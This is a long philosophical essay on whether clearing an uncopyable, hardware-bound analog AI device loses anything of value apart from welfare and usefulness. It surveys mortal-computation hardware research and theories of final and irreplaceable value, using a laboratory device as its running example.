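# The Value of Irreplaceable Trained AI Systems Apart from Their Welfare

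## Trained systems that cannot be copied, and the question of value without welfare

Almost every AI system in use in 2026 exists as a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the system on many machines. Some researchers are building hardware in which what a system learns depends on the physical peculiarities of one device and does not work on any other. If that device breaks, or its owner clears it for another job, the learning is lost. This raises the ethical question of whether the world loses anything of value when someone destroys such a system, supposing that it feels nothing and that nothing can go well or badly for it. Older debates about extinct species and destroyed artworks raise similar questions.

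Views on what value a trained system has apart from its welfare, if it cannot be copied, range from none beyond its usefulness to a value that no substitute can restore. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how such systems learn and a few terms from the theory of value.

### How a network learns, and why its weights copy exactly

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit in the network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its results to the next until the last layer gives the output.

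Training adjusts the weights. For example, if a network has a single weight, w = 0.5, an input of 2 gives an output of 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so the error falls as w rises. The training program moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which changes the output to 1.8 and reduces the error to 1.44. Training a large network adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way. Backpropagation, the standard method of finding the slopes, starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers using the chain rule of calculus.

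A system's learned state is everything in it that training changed and that its behaviour depends on. For an ordinary network, that means the weights. A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and its circuits read every bit as either 0 or 1, so small differences between memory chips do not affect the stored values. A technician can copy the bits, check them against the original and run the same arithmetic on a second machine. Such a network is a copyable system, and it does not depend on any particular chip.

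### Hardware that learns by its own quirks

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls digital models "immortal" because their software is separate from their hardware, but he notes that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise fabrication. A low-power analog device could give up that separation, as brains do, and learn by using the quirks of its own hardware. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the learned knowledge dies with the hardware.

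The saving comes from doing the arithmetic where the weights are stored. An analog circuit can hold a weight as a conductance, a measure of how readily an element lets current through. Applying a voltage across the element produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and when several elements join one wire, their currents add. The circuit thus multiplies and sums in place, whereas a digital machine must fetch each weight from memory. In a review, Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston write that a conventional computer uses nearly 100 times as much power to move data to and from off-chip memory as to do the calculations.

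No two analog elements are quite alike. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, explain that the weights written into an analog circuit therefore deviate from their intended values, which makes the network less accurate. Engineers must train the network, or at least fine-tune it, on the system that will run it. In *The Reciprocal tau-Cell*, Jin and Chaffey (2026) trained a small network in software to sort iris flowers into three species, then copied its weights into simulated circuits whose transistors differed at random in the voltage at which they switch on. With offsets of 1.3 thousandths of a volt, the copied weights still sorted 93.3% of the test flowers correctly. At 3 thousandths, median accuracy was 86.7%. At 5 thousandths, it was 76.7%, and the worst circuit fell to 53%. When the four worst circuits continued learning in place,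 their accuracy rose from 53–63% to 88–96%.

These were simulations of a circuit of about 600 transistors, tested on 30 flowers. The results are also less absolute than Hinton's phrase suggests, since the copied weights still worked almost as well under a mild mismatch and served as the starting point for the repair.

Learning in place needs a method that does not rely on an accurate model of the device, and backpropagation suits analog circuits badly, because it usually calls for extra circuitry whose own imperfections spoil the slopes. One alternative, coupled learning, runs the same circuit twice. In the free run the trainer applies the input voltages and lets the circuit settle. In the clamped run the trainer applies the same inputs while pushing the output towards the right answer. Each element then changes its weight in proportion to

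(ΔV_free)² − (ΔV_clamped)²,

where ΔV is the voltage drop across that element. Nothing in the rule refers to the rest of the circuit, and whatever defects the circuit has are present in both runs.

Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent*, trained a real device of this kind with no digital processor. It has 32 self-adjusting transistors joined at 16 nodes. A charged capacitor sets the weight of each transistor, so the device's learned state is a pattern of 32 charges. It learned to separate two classes of points on a plane about as well as a digital network with seven or eight weights. Defects still interfered with training, and the team had to keep the training push at a constant size because a push that shrank with the error was lost among the differences between components.

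Hinton does not present this as the likely future of AI. An older analog computer can pass on its knowledge only if a younger one learns to mimic its outputs, which he calls slow and painful. Thousands of identical digital copies, by contrast, can each study different data and pool the results by averaging their weight changes. He also thinks backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.

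### Ororbia and Friston's fuller notion

*Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) adopts Hinton's term but defines it much more strictly. It keeps his premise that the software cannot exist apart from the device that executes it, but it takes the living organism as its model, and its informal definition of a mortal computer has five conditions. The system has a boundary through which it senses and acts on its surroundings, and an internal model of them. It has characteristic states that it needs to persist, such as not overheating, and it seeks resources accordingly. It regulates itself to stay within those states. It infers, learns and selects by reducing a single quantity, free energy, which is roughly the mismatch between its model and what it senses. Finally, its designers fit software and hardware to each other from the start.

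Ororbia and Friston sort such systems by how far they can maintain themselves. The simplest only hold essential variables steady. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby's homeostat, an electromechanical regulator, did this by trying one configuration after another to keep a variable near its target. Systems in the most demanding class repair and reproduce themselves, and here Ororbia and Friston look to xenobots, small self-healing machines made of frog cells, and organoids, tissues grown from stem cells.

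On this definition, few hardware-bound systems are mortal computers. The 32-transistor network has no internal condition to keep steady and seeks no resources, and nothing in the circuit acts to stop its capacitors from losing their charge. The two ideas need separate names, so "hardware-bound system" here means only a system whose learned state doesn't work outside the device where it was learned.

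### How far such devices have got

Physical devices that learn in place remain tiny. According to Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, the largest physical network of the nonlinear type that Dillavou and colleagues used has 32 transistors. Pandey's group trained a 13,664-transistor network to produce grammatical sentences from a vocabulary of 122 tokens (words or similar units), but only in simulation. Larger physical networks have been trained using memristors, which are resistors that retain the effect of past electrical pulses. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) reports training up to 8,064 memristors in place, with accuracy that held for about a month.

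Other work is partly digital. In *Remotely programming the weights of a spintronic neural network* (2026), researchers trained a network of magnetic components to tell two kinds of drone apart with no test errors. The network computed its outputs in hardware, but an ordinary computer calculated the error after each change to the settings and kept or rejected the change. The settings are binary codes recorded outside the device, though they may not work as well on a second chip. In *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*, Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026) simulated learning by replaying the measured behaviour of more than 2,000 real memory devices. On the more erratic of two device types, backpropagation reached 31.5% on a standard image-recognition test and their own layer-by-layer rule reached 84.9%, which suggests that better learning rules can compensate for many hardware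 flaws.

*Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the largest programmable analog crossbar chips still hold under 10⁸ weights, against about 10¹² in the largest AI models. As a different remedy, the paper proposes building a finished model permanently into the hardware. The startup Taalas already does this in digital form with a chip that has the language model Llama 3.1 8B wired in. Such a chip cannot change, but it is not hardware-bound, because its weights existed as a file beforehand and the factory can make another.

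### Deleting a file and clearing a device

A library with two copies of *Middlemarch* has two books but only one novel. Philosophers call the novel the type and each book a token of it. This distinction helps separate three situations that are all described as "shutting down an AI system".

Suppose a company runs a model on ten thousand machines and wipes one of them. One token is gone, but thousands of the same type remain, and all of the learned state survives. Now suppose the company erases every copy of the weights, so that the type has no tokens left. Still, the system never depended on any particular disk, and a forgotten backup would restore it in full. The company could also have easily avoided the loss by keeping one file, as some developers have promised to do.

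A hardware-bound system can have only one working copy. Even if an engineer recorded every conductance in the device, setting another device to the same values would produce a system that behaves differently. Preserving the learned state therefore means keeping the device and giving up its other possible uses.

The example used throughout is a laboratory's only analog device of its kind, which has been learning from the laboratory's instruments for three years. Nobody can copy its learned state, and the device has no welfare. The laboratory now wants to train the hardware for a different project, which would overwrite that state but leave the chip intact. A new chip of the same make would not contain the learned state. Training it for three years with the same instruments might produce an equally capable device, but its learned state would be different.

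That the system is impossible to copy is a stipulation of the case. The pseudonymous forum writer the gears to ascension (2023), in *Hinton*, a post on Hinton's proposal, expects scanning such a chip to recover more of it than imitating its outputs would, and Jin and Chaffey's result points the same way. Preserving the system also takes more than storing it. Ulmann and colleagues note that analog weights may drift during operation and then need periodic retraining, so the owner must keep maintaining the device, and the state being preserved will change slightly over the years.

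### Welfare, usefulness and value for its own sake

Welfare is how well or badly things go for a being itself. A dog with a broken leg is badly off, but a bicycle with a bent wheel is merely in bad condition, and that matters only to whoever wanted to ride it.

Something has instrumental value if it is useful as a means to something else, as a train ticket is until the journey ends. Something has final value if it is worth having or preserving for its own sake. Pleasure is the least contested example, and many people would add friendship or knowledge. One thing can have both kinds of value, such as a friend who helps you move house. Value can also belong to a type or to a token, which is a particular instance of a type. Someone who spills coffee on a newspaper can buy another copy and lose only the price, because any copy will do. A child who loses a toy rabbit will not accept an identical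 one, because the child values that particular rabbit.

A pro tanto reason counts for something but can be outweighed. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is a reason to go, but the need to drive a stranger to hospital outweighs it. The promise still counts, which is why an apology is in order afterwards. For the laboratory device, the question is only whether the learned state gives the owner any reason to hesitate, apart from its usefulness. The owner could have such a reason and still be right to go ahead.

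The device is assumed, without argument, to have no welfare in order to isolate the question, and this assumption may well be false of some future machines. Ororbia and Friston expect that systems meeting their definition could raise questions of suffering and of rights. If the laboratory device did have a welfare, its owner would face a further and probably weightier consideration. Whether a system can be copied does not settle whether it has a welfare, and calling a hardware-bound system "mortal" does not imply that it has one.

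### Why "no one is harmed" does not settle the matter

If nothing is good or bad for the device, clearing it does not harm it, at least on the ordinary understanding of harm as making things go worse for someone. To conclude that clearing it loses nothing of value apart from its usefulness, we also need welfarism, the view that only welfare is good in itself. Welfarism is a serious position with able defenders, but it is a claim about what has value and does not follow from the meaning of "harm".

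Suppose a man finds a hand-drawn map of his valley, the only one of its kind, and burns it with the rubbish. Nobody else knew of it and nobody will ever miss it. Someone who says that burning it was a pity even though no one was harmed may be mistaken, but she has not contradicted herself. Harm can also occur without a loss of value, since the loser of a fair contest for a job is worse off than if she had won, yet nothing of value need have been lost.

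The device's lack of welfare does not show that clearing it harms no one. A researcher who would have learned something from its trained state, or a technician who had grown fond of it, may be worse off once it is gone, and welfarists count those losses in full.

None of this establishes that the learned state has final value. Being unrepeatable is not enough. The scratches on a kitchen table form a pattern that will never occur again, but nobody thinks this gives the next owner a reason not to sand it down. Anyone who thinks the laboratory's owner should hesitate has to explain what three years of learning gave the device that years of use did not give the table.

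## The view that nothing is lost except welfare and usefulness

A welfarist would answer that three years of learning gave the device nothing that counts in its own right. The owner should consider only how clearing it would affect people and animals. In *Welfarism*, the philosopher Ben Bramble states the view as a claim about possible worlds, which are complete histories of the universe. On this view, whether one world is better than another depends entirely on how the individuals in them fare.

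Welfarists disagree about what makes a life go well. *Achievement, welfare and consequentialism* describes welfarism as a structural restriction that whatever is good must be good for some being, and treats the question of which things are good for a being as separate. Hedonists count only pleasure, while others add knowledge or virtue. A welfarist can therefore hold that understanding the device is good for the researcher even if the work bores her.

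Aaron Smuts separates two claims that are both called welfarism: that welfare is the only thing good in itself, and that welfare is the only good that bears on morality. Someone who accepts only the second could still think that an unseen waterfall is good in itself, as long as its goodness gives nobody a moral reason to act. *Welfarism in moral theory* (Moore and Crisp 1996) defends a moral version, on which individual well-being is the only consideration that fundamentally matters. The laboratory's owner has no moral reason to hesitate on either claim, but only the first rules out a loss.

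### Whom one can wrong, and what has value

Sentientism is a different view, which McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, defines as the claim that a being is a moral patient if and only if it is sentient. A moral patient is a being whose interests others must take into account, and a sentient being has experiences that feel good or bad to it. A conscious being whose experiences were all neutral would not be a moral patient on this view. McClelland assumes sentientism without arguing for it, and notes that some philosophers think any kind of consciousness is enough for moral patienthood and others think consciousness has little to do with it.

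A sentientist concludes that the owner cannot wrong the laboratory device, since nothing feels good or bad to it. Clearing it might still lose something of value, because people can have duties about a thing that they do not owe to the thing. Roger Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, quotes the philosopher H. J. McCloskey's example of a great painting. Even if the last person in the universe had a duty to preserve it, that would not be a duty to the painting. A sentientist can say that burning the painting destroys something good, but a welfarist can say so only if someone is worse off for it.

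### The case for welfarism

Welfarists start from the thought that nothing would matter without sentient beings. If one asteroid shatters another in a universe that never contains a mind, it is hard to see how that makes things better or worse. Bramble adds that the most obvious goods, such as health, prosperity and the end of a conflict, seem good chiefly because they improve lives, and the most obvious evils seem bad because they make lives worse. It is natural to suppose that the same is true of all other goods and evils.

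Beauty and knowledge are the difficult cases for this view. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher, discussed them in *The Methods of Ethics*, and G. E. Moore quoted those passages at length and attacked them in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Sidgwick thought that anyone who considers the question calmly can justify the importance of such things only by what they contribute to the happiness of sentient beings. He added that ordinary opinion praises them roughly in proportion to the happiness they bring. People admire research most when it has proved fruitful, he argued, and tolerate apparently useless research because they have seen it pay off unexpectedly. When somebody disputes a line of inquiry, as opponents of vivisection did in his day, both sides argue about benefits and harms.

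Sidgwick admitted that this appeal to common opinion was not conclusive, since several cultivated people valued knowledge and art independently of the pleasure they gave. What people praise would also roughly match what pleases them if they enjoyed fine things because the things are fine. Bramble reports a similar objection from Susan Wolf, who argues that contact with great art does people so much good only because the art is already valuable. Achievement raises the same difficulty. Finishing a pointless task adds little to a life, so the welfarist has to explain what makes some tasks worth finishing.

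The case for welfarism is strongest when resources are scarce. Simon Keller, whom Bramble quotes, thinks non-welfarists should worry when their view recommends making some people worse off to uphold a value that benefits nobody. If the laboratory's next project would train the hardware to run a hearing aid, keeping the old learned state for its own sake would leave somebody hearing less well. Bramble points out that welfarists who care about how fairly welfare is distributed, as well as its total, face the same charge.

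### What the owner has to count

Suppose the device warns the laboratory's staff of faults in their instruments and saves them two hours of work a week. A new chip would need three years of training to do the same, so clearing the old one would mean about 310 extra hours of work for the staff, less whatever an ordinary program could save in the meantime. The owner adds the lost research on the device and the technician's sadness, and compares the total with the benefits of the new project. The three years already spent on training count only as evidence of what a replacement would require.

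A replacement that saved the staff two hours a week would fully make up for that part of the loss. But the technician is attached to this device, and an equally capable one may not console her. Wolf also argues that any single masterpiece makes little difference because people would have enjoyed another just as much. Bramble replies that each great work gives its own kind of benefit, so without Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* many people would be worse off in one respect. An irreplaceable device can matter in the same way, but only through the person who cares about it. If she gets only pleasure from it, an equal pleasure elsewhere leaves the total unchanged.

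Now suppose the laboratory closes and everyone who knew of the device dies. The device keeps running in a sealed room, where nobody would ever have found it, until an earthquake crushes it. A welfarist has to say that the earthquake made nothing worse.

### The beautiful world that no one sees

Sidgwick wrote that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". Moore replied that he did think this rational.

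1. One world is as beautiful as you can imagine, with mountains, rivers and sunsets in perfect proportion, and another is a heap of filth. Nobody ever has seen or ever could see either.
2. It is still better that the beautiful world should exist.
3. The difference cannot lie in what anyone experiences, since nobody experiences anything there.
4. So the existence of beauty has some value in itself, and Sidgwick was wrong to look for final value only in conscious life.

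Sidgwick would deny that Moore's beautiful world is better than his heap of filth, and Bramble's distinctions give two ways to do so. Narrow welfarists compare worlds only by the welfare of individuals who exist in both, so they must call two empty worlds incomparable. Wide welfarists don't require shared individuals and would presumably call the worlds equally good, since neither contains any welfare. Either group could fairly ask Moore to remove the animals as well as the people from the example, because a bird would do badly in the filth.

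Moore needed only one case in which beauty counts without an observer, and he conceded that in any real choice the effects on conscious beings would include something more important. Later in the same book he called the value of unseen beauty negligible beside the value of appreciating it. He eventually abandoned even this limited claim. Lamb recounts that Moore wrote in 1912 that nothing seems to be good in itself unless it contains some feeling, and in 1942 that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience. His change of mind does not refute the original intuition, but an intuition that its best-known defender gave up is a weak foundation for a theory. On his 1942 view, a device that runs unseen in a sealed room would also have no final value.

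Even if Moore was right in 1903, his test gives little support for valuing the device's learned state. His two worlds differ in beauty, and no one has suggested that a pattern of 32 charges is beautiful. The test also gives no reason to prefer one beautiful world to an equally beautiful one, whereas the question about the device is whether its own learned state matters when an equally good one could replace it.

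### The last man

Richard Routley (1973), in *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, described the last survivor of the world's collapse, who tries to kill every animal and plant he can, painlessly, we may suppose. Routley used the example to challenge a principle he considered central to Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves. Lamb sets out the argument in three steps, and a conclusion about value adds a fourth.

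1. If that principle is true, the last man may do what he does.
2. He may not.
3. So the principle is false.
4. What makes his conduct wrong is the value of the things he destroys, apart from any use to anyone.

Routley's 1973 paper did not mention final value. He and Val Routley introduced it in 1980, when they returned to the example and wrote that the last man destroys things of value. A welfarist can therefore either deny that the last man does wrong, or admit that he behaves badly but explain the fault by something other than the value of the forests. Don Mannison, an early critic, denied that the last man does wrong. He held that a world without valuers is a world without values, and asked what anyone could say to a person who did not share the intuition that the last man does wrong.

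Mannison's slogan cannot be true simply by definition. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, argue that people already understand the word "value", and that ordinary usage does not restrict it to what concerns human beings. Heathwood (2010) explains that the restriction is tempting because it is easy to confuse what is good for someone with what is good. When someone gets a thing that is good for her, her getting it is usually also a good thing.

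### Explaining the intuition away

Some of the outrage at the last man comes from his killing of animals. Even a painless death can deprive an animal of a good life, so most welfarists will condemn that part of what he does. A case from the philosopher Stanley Benn, whom Lamb quotes, avoids this complication. Benn thought that if everyone were certain to die next Christmas Day, people who care about art would feel additional regret if some outstanding works perished at the same moment. He offered this as plausible rather than proven, and Lamb doubts that many people share the feeling. People who imagine the case also enjoy paintings themselves, so it is hard to tell whether they regret the loss of the works or of the enjoyment.

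Some welfarists can find a benefit in preserving things even after everyone is dead. If a person's life goes better when her wishes come true, whether or not she learns of it, her wish that a forest outlive her is a reason to preserve it. Robert Elliot used this idea against the Routleys, taking as his example Richard Routley's own supposed desire, in 1978, that stands of mountain ash remain in 2078. But this protection depends on what people happen to want, and the last man's wish to see everything destroyed would count too. By the same reasoning, the sealed device would matter if its dead makers had wanted it to keep running.

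Habit also helps explain the intuition. Sidgwick noted that a man may devote himself to making beautiful things without thinking about who will see them, even though, in Sidgwick's view, they are worth producing only because people may see them. Laboratories that check before erasing anything lose fewer useful results, and people with that habit will feel uneasy about erasing something even when they know it is useless. This explains the unease well but doesn't show that it is mistaken. Someone could explain the belief that pain is bad in a similar way, since people who hold it treat each other better, and no welfarist would give up the belief for that reason.

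The last explanation concerns the destroyer's character. In *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments* (1983), Thomas Hill describes a wealthy man who bought a house with a fine garden and an old avocado tree, cut everything down and covered the yard with asphalt. Hill supposes, for the sake of argument, that the costs and benefits to people and animals balance, and asks why one might still feel uneasy. He doubts that intuitions about Moore's kind of value can settle this, since developers and nature lovers will have different ones, so he asks what sort of person would do such a thing. He compares a grandson who pretends devotion to his grandmother for her money, then secretly spits on her grave. The spitting may harm nobody and violate no right, but it shows something bad about him. Hill argues that indifference to nature often reveals a lack of the traits from which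 humility and gratitude usually grow.

Welfarists can borrow Hill's idea, although he was arguing against the assumption that only rights and welfare matter morally. Those whose welfarism is only a claim about what is good can accept it unchanged. Those who agree with Moore and Crisp must add that humility and gratitude matter because people who have them treat others well.

In *Why Old Things Matter*, Simon James applies the idea of humility to lifeless things. Many people doubted the climber Cesare Maestri's claim to have climbed Cerro Torre in Patagonia. In 1970 he returned with a petrol-powered compressor and drove more than 400 bolts into the mountain. James argues that a humble person would have been reluctant to suddenly change a form that took millions of years to develop, and that Maestri put his own story first. James does not claim that the mountain lost any value, but he thinks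 that Maestri's motive alone does not explain the fault and that the explanation must also refer to something about the mountain, which he takes to be the history its shape embodies.

### Whether the character explanation stands alone

James himself says that a person who throws an ordinary lump of coal on the fire shows no lack of humility. If forests were like coal in every respect that matters, felling them would reveal no more about a person than burning coal does. Perhaps, then, we think badly of the last man because we already believe that what he destroys is worth keeping. If so, the appeal to his character assumes the value it was meant to replace.

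Hill later accepted this for one virtue, an openness to what is good in all sorts of things. In Hill (2006), *Finding Value in Nature*, he says that this virtue requires people to value nature for its own sake only if nature is valuable for its own sake. If it isn't, appreciating it is optional. Hill thinks nature is valuable for its own sake, and he explains this without supposing that values exist as properties independent of valuers. On his account, a thing that is valuable for its own sake has features that make it worthy of being valued, and people who value it for its own sake need not be making any mistake. A welfarist cannot use this account, because it is a defence of final value.

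Hill's earlier argument relies on the claim that people who care nothing for nature usually lack other good traits too, and does not depend on final value. Hill allows exceptions. The argument does not count against a careful owner who looks for other uses for the device, thanks the people who trained it, and gives the technician time to finish her notes before clearing the device.

James's explanation may also work without appealing to final value, but it requires the object to have a long history. The scratches on a kitchen table also embody a history, but sanding them off is not arrogant. James doubts that humility would give anyone a reason to take special care of the only surviving statue from a batch made in 1990, which suggests that a device with three years of learning is much too young for his explanation to apply.

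We can also test the explanation with cases in which no one causes the destruction. Hill says that if human beings vanished tomorrow, many of us would count it a further misfortune if the earth became a lifeless, smouldering rock. He allows that concern for animals accounts for much of this judgment, and for some people all of it. Whatever is left cannot be a judgment about anyone's character, because no one has done anything. The same is true of any sense of loss we feel when an earthquake crushes the device in the sealed room. But that sense is faint at best, and much fainter than it is for a forest, so a welfarist has little to explain away.

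## The view that some things have a value no substitute can restore

People who oppose a dam or a demolition often argue that something should be preserved because nothing could replace it. Martin (1979), in *The Concept of the Irreplaceable*, points out that smallpox was irreplaceable, and eradicating it was a great good. Yet the argument sounds right when applied to Abu Simbel, the Egyptian temple that engineers saved from the water behind the Aswan Dam.

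Everything is unique in some respect, so the claim that a thing is irreplaceable is incomplete until someone names the kind of which it is the only possible member. Martin thinks the argument also needs a premise that people usually leave out:

1. Necessarily, X is the only member of kind K.
2. Kind K ought to have a member.
3. So X ought to exist.

Smallpox satisfies the first premise and fails the second, since nobody thinks there ought to be a disease like it.

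Martin explains "ought" in terms of the moments that could come next, some of which are better than others. Something ought to be the case if, for every next moment that lacks it, there is a better one that has it. In any next moment without X, kind K is empty, because nothing else could belong to it. Since K ought to have a member, there is a better next moment in which it has one, and that member can only be X. X therefore ought to exist.

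The result for the laboratory device depends on how we describe its kind. The kind "devices that can spot faults in these instruments" ought to have a member, because the staff need one. Only one device belongs to it today, but a new chip could join it after three years of training. Since Martin's definition covers only the next moment, his argument supports keeping the old device only until the new one is ready. The kind "devices with exactly these connection strengths" will almost certainly never have another member, but nothing supports the second premise for that kind. A narrower description makes a thing easier to call irreplaceable, but it also makes it harder to say why anything that fits the description ought to exist.

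### Keeping things for their history

Martin next looks for a moral theory that could explain why some kinds ought to have members. He tries preference utilitarianism, which judges acts by how well their consequences satisfy people's preferences. It accounts for many cases. The cinchona tree was worth keeping because it was the only source of the malaria drug quinine, and natural diamonds mattered less once industry had synthetic ones.

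Utilitarianism fails when people want to keep something for its history. Suppose gardeners with bulldozers built a second Yosemite Valley in a year. Martin thinks it would not be equivalent to the valley that natural forces made over eons. But a utilitarian compares only possible futures, and those comparisons would come out the same if the past were entirely different but the present and every possible future were unchanged. So for a utilitarian, the way the valley came about cannot in itself be a reason to keep it.

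Utilitarians can still count history indirectly, because people care about it. Martin finds this partly convincing. He thinks it would be perfectly moral to dam Yosemite if nobody now or later cared about it, other things being equal. He also sees no point in a secret wilderness park that nobody ever knows about, and would presumably say the same of a device running in a sealed room.

But he doesn't think that satisfying people's feelings is always enough. If he secretly swapped the first dollar you ever earned for an indistinguishable one from his own wallet, he thinks that would be wrong, even though you would never find out and your attitudes would stay the same. He adds that the swap would mar the world even if a clever dog made it, to show that his dishonesty is not the only thing wrong with it.

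Even in the dog example, you still want to keep that particular dollar, so a welfarist who counts fulfilled wishes can call the swap a loss to you. Martin also thinks it perfectly moral to throw away the keepsakes of the dead, which suggests that the dollar's value lasts only as long as somebody cares about it. He leaves readers to choose between finding fault with utilitarianism and giving up some intuitions about old things.

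### A connection with the past

Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, agrees that a thing's history can make it worth valuing, but denies that this makes it irreplaceable. He holds that an object is meaningfully irreplaceable if and only if no plausible substitute would be valuable in the same way. Some such test is needed because everything has its own history, and it would be absurd to call everything irreplaceable. He imagines a man who treats every object he has ever handled as a relic, mistaking differences between objects for differences in value.

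An object's history makes it valuable only in some respect that we can name. Two heirlooms may be valuable in the same way because both belonged to your great-grandmother, even if one was kept in a kitchen and the other in a drawer. In an example Matthes borrows from the philosopher Christopher Grau, someone who values a guitar because Jimi Hendrix played it could accept any other guitar he played, but perhaps no other would do if she values it because he played it at Woodstock.

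Matthes also describes a world in which a grandfather's ring splits in two, as a cell does, so that both rings share the original's whole past. Each could then replace the other, but the family would still value them for their history. Conversely, the last umbrella in a world that could make no more would be irreplaceable but still only a tool. Similarly, a key that nobody can copy is awkward to lose, but being uncopyable gives nobody a reason to keep it once the lock is gone. A device fitted to one laboratory's instruments is much like that key.

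Matthes thinks that old things matter because they connect us with the past. We cannot visit the eighteenth century, but the desk at which Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence was there and is still with us. Still, a thing does not matter just because it was present in the past. A piece of lint may have survived the Great Fire of London without anyone valuing it. The laboratory's kettle was present for the same three years as the device. The device is more closely connected with those years because the instruments' readings shaped it, but that connection is worth having only if something significant happened in that time.

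Somebody must also be able to make the connection. In his doctoral dissertation, *Engaging with the Past*, Matthes argues that there is no reason to preserve even the *Mona Lisa* if nobody can engage with it. On this view, too, the earthquake in the sealed room destroys nothing that anyone had reason to save.

### Properties that no new object can acquire

Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, gives a fuller account, in which an object's value does not depend on its being the only one of its kind. She imagines that a demon destroys the Sistine Chapel and today's best architects and artists build a new chapel with even more impressive art. The world might then contain more artistic value than before, but there would still be reason to mourn the old chapel. If the old chapel's value had been only an amount, we would even have had a reason to knock it down to make room for the better one.

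Her explanation starts from the fact that some properties can't be gained by anything that doesn't already have them. Any number of things can become red or fuzzy, but nothing can now become a painting by Michelangelo. Several objects can share such a property, as Michelangelo's paintings do. Nearly everything has some property of this sort, even a dirty penny, which has no irreplaceable value. Irreplaceable value depends on whether the object's value rests on such a property.

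Bradford's earlier paper, *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, treated properties such as "painted by Monet" as making an object good in themselves. That could produce millions of basic goods, such as having belonged to Fred Astaire or having been part of the *Titanic*. The 2024 account adds a step between such properties and an object's goodness. Being made in the seventeenth century makes a chair antique, and being antique is what is good about it. Antiqueness is a general property, as are artistic greatness and showing great talent, and anything can become antique by lasting long enough. An object has irreplaceable value when good-making properties like these depend on properties that no new object can acquire.

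She sets aside cases where something is irreplaceable to a particular person. A child's drawing on the refrigerator may be irreplaceable to a parent, which gives other people a reason to look after it for the parent's sake, but not for its own. The technician's fondness for the laboratory device likewise gives her colleagues a reason to look after it for her sake.

Bradford describes how irreplaceable value is structured if it exists, but does not try to prove that anything has it. She assumes that artworks and historical artifacts have final value (she calls it intrinsic) and offers no theory of why being antique is good. A welfarist can accept her account of the structure and deny that anything fits it. Bradford also leaves open the possibility that our reasons to protect such objects are ultimately for the sake of the people who care about them.

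In *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, Westeren (2025) argues that some things have irreplaceable value and that climate policy should give priority to preserving them. The thesis builds on beliefs about value that Westeren takes to be very widely held. One reason for this choice is that a policy needs the support of the people who bear its burdens. That many people hold these beliefs is a good reason for governments to respect them, but it is much weaker evidence that they are true.

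### Whether every trained network is irreplaceable

If unrepeatable features were enough to give something a value no substitute could restore, every trained network would have that value. Suppose each of the 32 charges in the device that Dillavou and colleagues built could take 100 distinguishable levels. There would be 100³², or 10⁶⁴, possible patterns, and a pattern picked at random would almost certainly never occur again. But networks usually start from random weights, which are as unlikely to recur as trained ones. By that standard, a device that has learned nothing would have the same claim to protection as one that has learned for three years.

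The earlier Bradford paper gives other reasons to doubt that uniqueness adds value. Every snowflake is said to be unique, but it is implausible that each has final value, and a toothbrush does not become precious because a factory error gave it a unique shape. Some philosophers reply that uniqueness only increases value that a thing already has. Bradford argues that we would then have some reason to destroy all the Stradivarius violins but one, to make the survivor unique, and she thinks we have none. On that view, a laboratory with two trained devices would also have some reason to clear one to make the other unique.

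Bradford's own account faces a similar problem, which she illustrates with a man called Nathan watching a sunset. Another sunset may never put the same shades of tangerine and cerise side by side. If that makes its beauty irreplaceable, then perhaps all value is irreplaceable, and the term no longer distinguishes anything. Bradford answers that each colour can occur again even if the combination cannot, and that irreplaceable value requires properties that no new thing could come to have. The same is true of connection strengths, since another device could have any one of them.

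This answer is not fully satisfying, because having a certain combination of colours is arguably a property too. She concedes this in a footnote and simply rules out properties of that type. One can also make the objection without appealing to combinations, since each speck of dust in Nathan's clouds has its own path through history, and the sunset's beauty depends partly on the dust.

Her better answer is that properties can be more or less central to what makes a thing good. If we swapped the specks for similar ones with a different past, the sunset would be just as beautiful, so their history is peripheral. She contrasts this with the patina on an early nineteenth-century Shaker chair, where the history of the dirt is central. If the dirt had built up in this century instead of over two hundred years, the patina would be fake and the chair would lose part of what makes it valuable. She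 doesn't say exactly how central a property has to be.

The device's exact connection strengths, like the dust, are peripheral. They drift a little as it runs without making it worse at spotting faults, and another device could do the same work with quite different strengths. Its history may be peripheral too. If it had learned from identical instruments in the next room, or started a year earlier, it would be no worse in any respect the laboratory has mentioned.

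Whether something can be copied therefore matters little in Bradford's account. Even an atom-for-atom duplicate of a Stradivarius would not be a violin that Stradivari made, and a perfect duplicate of the device would not have spent three years in the laboratory. A device that no engineer can copy may still have nothing in its past that makes it good. Its owner needs to know whether any property that makes it good depends on the history of that particular device.

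### What the device's history could make good

Clearing the device is more like sanding the Shaker chair than burning it, because the chip survives and loses only what it gained through use. A property that makes the device good gives the owner a reason to hesitate before clearing it only if that property depends at least partly on the learned state.

Suppose the device was the first of its kind to learn continuously for three years. No later device can be the first, and being a landmark in engineering could be a good-making property in the way that being antique is. But the chip would still be the first after its owner cleared it, so the loss would be closer to damage than to destruction. Bradford allows for this, since she thinks a seventeenth-century object in good condition has more irreplaceable value than one in poor condition, even though good condition is an ordinary property that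 anything can have.

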